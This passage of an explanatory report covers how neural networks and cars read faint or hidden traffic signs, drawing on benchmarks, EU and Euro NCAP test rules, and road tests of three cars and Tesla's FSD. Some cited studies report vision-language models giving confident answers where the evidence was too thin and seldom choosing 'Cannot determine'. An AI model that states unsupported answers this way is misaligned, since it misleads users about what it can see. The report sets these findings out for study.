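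A network trained without text can also do well on signs. Garg and Aich (2025), in *Mapillary Vistas Validation for Fine-Grained Traffic Signs*, found that DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, consistently beat the vision-language models they tested at distinguishing types of sign. Its predecessor, DINO, was among the weakest networks on TS-1M, but it was trained only on ImageNet, whereas DINOv2 was trained on about 142 million images.

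The best evidence that text itself helps comes from experiments that change the text but keep the same image network. When Zhao and colleagues added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule to LLaVA's training and test prompts, its accuracy on the full test set rose from 94.1% to 97.0%, the highest in the study. CLIP gained only 0.3 points. The wording of the test prompts has to match the training prompts, however. A CLIP model retrained on class names alone fell from 95.5% to 67.4% when the descriptions were added at test time.

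*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) used text to train ordinary sign classifiers. Its method, LAMDA, rewards a classifier during training if its features for a sign match text vectors for the sign's name and description. LAMDA made all four networks tested more robust to shadows, projected light and printed patches, on both German and American signs. The gains reached as much as 12.5 points for shadows and 13.2 for light. The shadows, light and patches were deliberate attacks, so the gains may differ for natural shadows, such as a tree's. The text vectors come from a version of CLIP, so they may carry some of what that model learned from its pictures.

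A researcher could separate the two explanations by pretraining one image network twice on the same pictures, once with captions and once without, and then retraining both versions on signs in the same way.

### Why MAE did worst

MAE had the lowest accuracy of all 19 networks, both on the full test set and on small crops, although its pretraining in filling in hidden patches might be expected to help when detail is missing. SimMIM, which had similar pretraining, came seventh on small crops.

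The most likely cause is the design of the image network. MAE, DINO and the plain ViT scored lowest on small crops, and all three use the same transformer and were pretrained only on ImageNet. SimMIM, which scored higher, uses Swin, which compares patches within small windows before combining them over larger areas. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a built-in focus on local patterns suits traffic signs, and Swin's windows provide some of that. CLIP did best with the same transformer as MAE, so the design seems to be a handicap mainly when the pretraining data are limited.

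In the small-crop test, signs are hidden only by obstacles that happen to be in the photographs. MAE's low score is therefore no evidence about whether its pretraining helps with partly hidden signs. Lazar and colleagues provide a little evidence on pretraining and occlusion. In their test, DINOv2 correctly labeled 63% of quarter-hidden signs as a quarter hidden, compared with 52% for a transformer trained from scratch. For half-hidden signs, the figures were 57% and 52%.

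### GPT-4o on covered British signs

*Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model from OpenAI, on 30 British signs. The researchers left 100%, 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% or 10% of each image visible. They covered the rest with one solid rectangle, which either extended up from the bottom edge or was placed at random.

They prompted GPT-4o in four ways: with a plain request, a request to reason in four steps, a request to work through three fixed stages, and a chain of three "specialists" that passed on their findings. Three runs of each method gave 4,680 answers. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference description. With a separate prompt, it judged only whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

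| Visible part of the image | Scored above 7 | Scored above 7 and matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% |

These shares, calculated from the paper's counts, combine all four methods and both kinds of covering. The sharpest drop comes between 50% and 30% visibility. At 30% visibility or less, good answers are so rare that most of the rest are probably little better than guesses. The main network in the Kyrgyz experiment also failed mostly on signs more than 50% to 60% hidden.

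Scores fell more gradually when the rectangle covered the sign from the bottom up, which left the top visible for longer. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average score from 4.94 to 5.33, while the chain of specialists lowered it to 3.41.

High scores were also less reliable on heavily covered signs. Among answers that scored above 7, 22% failed the matching test at full visibility, compared with 54% to 63% at 30% visibility or less. The latter range is based on only 157 answers.

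The matching test was probably too strict. One of the researchers checked 49 answers by hand and accepted 17 that GPT-4o had rejected, but rejected none that it had accepted. The scores from 0 to 10 agreed well with the researcher's own. Even by these more lenient scores, GPT-4o did well on only 60% of the uncovered signs, so covering was not its only difficulty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

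### Answers without evidence

A model that can't identify a covered sign would be safer if it declined to answer. *Beyond Accuracy* doesn't report how often GPT-4o did so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested whether models do this, using computer-generated pictures of rooms. They placed one object in front of another and asked about the hidden object's position, distance or size. When less than 5% of the hidden object was visible, the correct answer was "Cannot determine", which was always one of the options.

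| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Chose "Cannot determine" when correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% |

GPT-5.4 was more accurate than GPT-4o on answerable questions, but it gave a definite answer to nearly four fifths of the unanswerable ones. GPT-4o declined more often, partly because it was more cautious in general. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check first whether the object was visible raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. Additional training worked better and improved both results for a small open model.

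A model's internal values may show that an image is unreadable even when its answer does not. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on pairs of videos of physical events, where only one video in each pair showed enough to work out the outcome. The models seldom declined to answer when a video showed too little. Yet given a random video of each kind, a simple program that read the models' internal values could tell which was which up to 91% of the time. Developers with access to a model's internal values might build a similar program to flag unreadable signs, but the evidence so far comes from rooms and physics videos, not from roads.

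### Newer models and undamaged signs

Recent tests of general-purpose models on traffic signs have mostly used undamaged signs. *SignReasoner* reports that the best open model without special training, InternVL3-78B, correctly described 68.0% of a set of complex signs, and calls this far too low for practical use.

Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues (2025), in *SignRAG*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 for the official codes of 303 American signs shown in perfect images. Each gave the right code for fewer than 10%, which may reflect poor recall of codes such as "R2-1" more than an inability to read the signs. The team's own system has Gemini describe the sign, finds the five most similar descriptions in a catalogue, and has a language model choose among them. It identified 95.6% of the perfect images and 82.5% of 181 signs photographed from a car.

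The catalogue describes a speed-limit sign as having a "two-digit number", whatever the number is. The system can therefore be scored as fully correct on a speed-limit sign without distinguishing a 30 from an 80. A carmaker would need to add a step that reads the digits.

### What a car can run

Zhao and colleagues measured speed on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The table gives the computation per crop, in billions of arithmetic operations.

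| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Crops per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 446 |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 434 |
| ConvNeXt | 50.2 | 8.7 | 254 |
| CLIP | 149.6 | 39.7 | 294 |
| BLIP | 223.7 | 67.2 | 122 |
| BLIP-2 | 3,756 | 612 | 4 |
| LLaVA | 7,063 | 6,217 | 8 |

A camera that takes 25 frames a second with four signs in view produces 100 crops a second. CLIP is fast enough for that on this card, but LLaVA is not. A car's computer is usually much slower, but it doesn't have to classify every sign in every frame. CLIP also needs less computation in a car than one would expect from the table, because the class names don't change. The manufacturer can calculate their vectors in advance and install only the image network, which takes about 18 billion operations per crop, still twice as many as ConvNeXt and about 300 times as many as MobileNetV3.

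Whether this is worthwhile depends on how early the car needs to read the sign. CLIP misclassifies 6.9% of small crops and MobileNetV3 misclassifies 12.1%. But a sign that covers 10 by 10 pixels at 200 metres, as in the example from Lazar and colleagues, covers 30 by 30 at about 67 metres. At 50 km/h, the car then has nearly five seconds to read the sign before passing it. For small, clear signs, CLIP's main advantage may therefore be that it can read them earlier. A branch or a faded digit may still cause errors close up, and TS-1M doesn't show how much CLIP would help there.

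The largest models are better suited to work outside the car. The system by Zhu and colleagues took an average of four seconds per sign, and up to 32. A car at 50 km/h travels about 55 metres in four seconds. The team recommends the system for processing recorded images, where such delays are harmless. LAMDA uses text only during training. MohajerAnsari and colleagues then discard the text vectors and keep an ordinary classifier, so the text does not slow recognition in the car.

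## Speed-limit recognition in cars on the road

Cars on sale combine a sign classifier with a detector, software that decides which limit applies and, usually, a map. The driver sees only the limit this system chooses. In June 2026 the British testing organisation Thatcham Research published road tests of three cars, which failed to show the right limit at between 10% and 26% of the places where it changed. Good classifiers misread fewer than 1% of the cropped sign images in the German benchmark, but Thatcham's figures include errors from the whole system, and they don't show how many involved faint or covered signs.

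### What European law requires

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) shows the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or tries to keep the car within it. The driver can override the system or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. EU law has required ISA in new vehicle types since July 2022 and in all newly registered vehicles since July 2024, according to Europalov's *Sikkerhetsfororordningen for motorvogner 2019*, a Norwegian summary of the rules.

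Sources conflict on whether intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is mandatory in Britain. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes it as mandatory. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, wrote in July 2024 that it was not, but expected carmakers to fit it anyway (RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*). Northern Ireland follows the EU rules (I Love Claims' *GSR2 makes ADAS mandatory from 7 July*).

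*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements, including two tests of whether a car shows the right limit. In the first, the car passes at least three different speed-limit signs that are missing from its map, and must show each limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign. The second is a 400 km drive on public roads, at least 15% of it in darkness, during which the car may use its map. The car must show the right limit for 90% of the total distance and for 80% of the distance on each type of road (urban, rural and motorway).

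Neither test requires a car to recognize faint or partly hidden signs. The requirements apply only to fully uncovered signs without significant fading, damage or loss of reflectivity. The sign must also be clearly visible from the car for at least one second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow.

On the 400 km drive, testers leave out any stretch where the limit depends on a partly obstructed sign, such as one behind leaves or a parked vehicle. The carmaker can ask them to count such a stretch if the car showed the right limit, but wrong limits after obstructed signs never lower the score. For example, a car that showed the right limit for 341 of 380 countable kilometres would score 89.7% and fail. If it also showed the right limit for 15 km after obstructed signs, the carmaker could ask to have those kilometres counted, and the car would pass with 356 out of 395, or 90.1%.

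The Commission reasons that the driver remains responsible for the speed and that the tests should not demand more than an average driver can do. It would be odd to refuse approval to a car because an overgrown hedge hid a sign. But testers have to identify the obstructed signs to exclude them, so they could report the results for those signs separately. The public could then compare how well cars on sale read clear and obstructed signs.

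The regulation also requires the car to signal to the driver when a sign is obstructed, missing or ambiguous, and to show a question mark beside any limit it assumes. Showing the driver this uncertainty is sensible, but the car must first detect that there was a sign it could not read. If a hedge hides the whole sign and the map doesn't list it, the car will probably keep showing the old limit with no question mark.

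### Accuracy by distance and by limit change

Thatcham's team drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) in more than three weeks. The team scored each car by distance, as the EU does, and also by the share of limit changes it displayed correctly. It ignored delays of up to two seconds. The fullest account of the test is Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

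| Car | Right limit, by distance | Right limit, by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars were above the EU's 90% threshold by distance, yet the MG got about one change in four wrong.

The two scores differ because a missed sign often affects only a short distance. Suppose a car drives 20 km on country roads and the limit changes ten times. The car misses the 30 sign at the start of a village, shows 60 for the 500 metres to the other end, and reads the other nine signs correctly. It shows the correct limit for 19.5 of the 20 km, or 97.5%, but after only nine of the ten changes, or 90%.

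The published scores also give a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. If every wrong stretch begins with a missed change, then

share of distance wrong = share of changes wrong × (average length of an error / average distance between changes).

The MG's average error lasted about a third of the average distance between speed-limit changes (8.7% divided by 25.7% is 0.34). The ratio was 0.17 for the BMW and about 0.12 for the Tesla. Either the cars mostly missed signs at the start of short stretches, or they soon corrected their errors using the map or another sign.

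Short stretches with low limits are often meant to protect pedestrians. A 20 mph zone outside a school, for example, might be 300 metres long. If the urban part of the EU's test drive is 100 km long, a car is allowed to be wrong for 20 km of it, so it could miss 66 such zones and still pass if it got everything else right. Counting changes in the limit instead of distance avoids this problem, but then an error that lasts 100 metres counts as much as one that lasts 10 km.

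Neither score measures how far off the displayed limit was. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that when the Tesla showed the wrong limit, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The car that makes the fewest errors may therefore not make the least dangerous ones.

Thatcham Research, which says it advises motorists, insurers and vehicle makers, has a professional interest in the subject and will use the results in a risk rating for insurers. It tested only three cars, too few to estimate an average for the market, although it told Autocar that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The press accounts don't give the number of limit changes each car passed. If it was 500, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the MG and 3 for the BMW, so the difference between those two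 is probably real.

### Speed limits that don't exist

All three cars at times displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, which are not legal limits in the UK. If the adaptive cruise control follows such a reading, the car may brake or accelerate hard. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that Al-Ani proposes a filter that discards any reading that is not one of the country's recognised limits.

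A filter that accepts only the speed limits used in a given country needs little computation, and it would catch some of the misreadings that occlusion causes. British roads normally use limits from 20 to 70 mph in steps of 10, so the filter would reject a 30 misread as an 80 but accept a 30 misread as a 50.

After the software rejects a reading, it is safer to wait for another frame or use the map than to substitute the legal limit with the next-highest score. Substitution would produce the right answer for the leaf-covered 30 sign that the network took for an 80. But some of the strange readings may have been correct readings of signs on private land, such as a 5 mph sign at the entrance to a car park, and replacing those with a legal limit would create a new error.

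### Euro NCAP's longer road test

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety star ratings, used to check speed-limit displays on a 60-mile drive and on a test track. According to Autocar, it rated speed assistance "adequate" in both the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which it grouped with the i5. In Thatcham's test, the MG got more than two and a half times as many speed-limit changes wrong as the BMW, a difference the old rating did not show.

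Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires a much longer drive than the previous procedure, at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, with at least 10% of the distance after sunset. Of the 20 points for speed assistance, two are for distance and two are for events, which are scored separately. An event is any change in the legal limit or the displayed limit, so a car that wrongly changes its display to 100 makes an error even if the legal limit stays the same. The definition contains no exception for covered or faded signs.

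To earn the points for distance, a car must be right for more than 80% of the distance driven. The threshold for events is less clear. The November draft of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024) also set it at more than 80%, but the July 2026 version gives it as "> 80 -10%". A car that scored like the MG in Thatcham's test would earn the points if this means 70%, but not if it means 80%. Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90%, which the BMW would only just reach.

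The test route in each country is only 5% to 10% urban and at least 60% highway. Parked vans and street trees may therefore affect the result less than they affect someone who drives mostly in town. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has drafted its own test, *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), which also sets requirements for displaying the limit.

### Finding the stage that failed

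None of these scores separates the camera's performance from that of the map or the software, or clear signs from faint or covered ones. Auto Express gives two hints about the causes of errors. The Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data were poorer, and it had trouble with LED signs, though only the LED problem concerns how a sign looks to a camera.

To identify the source of an error, testers would need to save the camera image, the classifier's output, the speed limit in the map and the limit on the display each time the limit changes.

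| What the saved data show | Where the error arose |
|---|---|
| A hedge hides the whole sign, and the map has the old limit | Road and map |
| The sign is visible, but there is no crop of it | Detector |
| The crop shows a 30, and the classifier's answer is "80" | Classifier |
| The classifier's answer is "30", and the display shows 50 | Software that chooses the limit |

With a condition tag for each sign, the same data would also yield a condition split.

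In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches. The test covered about 400 km over three days, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The group's own summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), states that the car displayed the wrong limit in the great majority of the 30 km/h zones. In many of them, the screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 sign, then gave the limit as 50.

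In those cases the classifier was right, so neither better training nor a cleaner sign would have helped, but a tester who noted only the display would have recorded a misread sign. The cause is unknown. The software may have fallen back on the usual limit for towns. The EU's catalogue of signs gives 50 km/h as the expected response to a Belgian town-entry sign, and allows 30 km/h for systems that can tell which region they are in.

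The car's speed is even weaker evidence about sign recognition, because a speeding car may have read the sign correctly. Tesla's FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the tested 30 km/h sections in the Brussels region, averaging 44 km/h in those cases. But Tesla lets the system drive faster than the posted limit, which "quite surprised" Sweden's transport agency, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026).

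Johanna.be is an advocacy group and tested one system in one small area. Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions about the findings, but earlier that month it had published its own study, which concluded that cars with FSD do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. Neither point bears on the mismatch between sign and display, which is visible on the car's screen.

### How common hidden signs are

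In an RAC survey of 1,412 British motorists, 19% said they had accidentally broken the speed limit because foliage blocked a sign, and 5% had missed a give-way sign for the same reason. Eichler (2026), in *Overgrown gardens are blocking road signs, RAC warn*, also reports that 94% had seen signs obscured by branches, trees or hedges, and that more than half see them frequently.

These figures are percentages of drivers, not of signs. Even if only one sign in 1,000 is overgrown, a driver who passes 3,000 different signs has a 95% chance of meeting at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The 94% is therefore compatible with either a very small or a large share of hidden signs. The answers also rely on memory, and drivers cannot report hidden signs they never noticed.

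A count of actual signs is more useful to a carmaker because it gives the share of limit changes at which the camera is likely to fail. The 2007 survey counted about 2.3% of highway signs as badly damaged, but it covered damage rather than foliage and is almost 20 years old. If 2% of speed-limit signs were unreadable and the camera failed at all of them, they would account for about a fifth of the BMW's errors and less than a tenth of the MG's. These figures are only illustrative, because the true share of unreadable signs on Thatcham's routes is unknown and the map would have supplied some of the missing limits.

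### Maps as a substitute for the sign

When no camera can read a sign, the most direct remedy is to get the speed limit from a map. The Commission describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art, but its regulation doesn't require a map.

If the software uses the map only when the camera has no reading, as in Mazda's cars, the map can make up for missed signs but not misread ones. Suppose that at 100 limit changes the camera reads 90 signs correctly, misses eight and misreads two, while the map is right 95% of the time. The map then supplies the right limit for 7.6 of the eight missed signs on average, raising the number of correct limits from 90 to 97.6. The two misread signs stay wrong, even though the map usually has the right limit for them.

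Under the regulation, a real numerical sign should always take precedence over other information in the car, so correcting misread signs by trusting the map more would conflict with it. The rule makes sense because most maps will not include a temporary limit of 30 at roadworks. When the camera and the map strongly disagree, the system could instead check later frames.

The calculation also assumes that the camera and the map fail independently. On country roads, where the Tesla's map data were weaker, hedges may also cover more signs, and both would then tend to fail in the same places.

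Carmakers must also offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, and must keep the system reliable for 14 years. Owners of older cars may have to pay for updates, and some will presumably skip them. Euro NCAP gives one point for over-the-air updates at least every quarter and two points for cars that stream speed limits while driving.

### Trimming, cleaning and replacing signs

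Cutting back plants that cover a speed-limit sign can reveal a digit that no classifier could infer. It also helps human drivers and cars that will never receive new software. In Britain, councils can order householders to cut back an overgrown plant within 14 days, and those who ignore the order risk a fine of up to £1,000.

Councils first have to find the signs that need attention. Cars with both a camera and a map could help, since a mapped sign that hundreds of cars pass without detecting is probably hidden, damaged or gone. One car's failure is weak evidence, because a truck may have blocked its view. Failures that begin in May and stop in November would suggest that leaves are covering the sign.

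Faded signs need cleaning or replacement, and a standard has to specify when. The American minimum for red signs is a contrast ratio, which would not be enough on its own for a speed-limit sign with black digits. If the reflective coating ages until it returns a quarter of the light it once did, the ratio stays the same, but the difference in brightness between the digits and the background also falls to a quarter, as it would on a dimly lit sign. A standard for these signs therefore also needs a minimum for how much light the white background reflects.

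LED signs can have low contrast on camera even when people see them clearly. Their lamps usually flash too fast for the eye to notice, but a camera in daylight may expose each frame for only a thousandth of a second. If a sign flashes 100 times a second and is lit for 2 of every 10 milliseconds, a 1-millisecond exposure catches some light in only about 30% of frames. In the rest, the sign looks switched off. If the sign lights its rows of lamps in turn, a frame can also contain half a digit, which resembles occlusion.

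The EU regulation requires a refresh rate of at least 1,000 flashes a second. At that rate, a one-millisecond exposure spans a full cycle and always collects the same amount of light. But the regulation governs the approval of cars, and older signs will remain on the roads until the authorities replace them. Until then, carmakers can lengthen the exposure, which increases motion blur, or combine several frames.

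The Commission encourages member states to place speed-limit signs correctly, to mark the start and end of every zone, and to add signs at junctions where the limit is unclear. Repeating a limit on the other side of the road or a little further on would also help with occlusion, because one tree or truck seldom hides both signs. It would help much less in fog or when the windscreen is dirty, because these obscure both signs.
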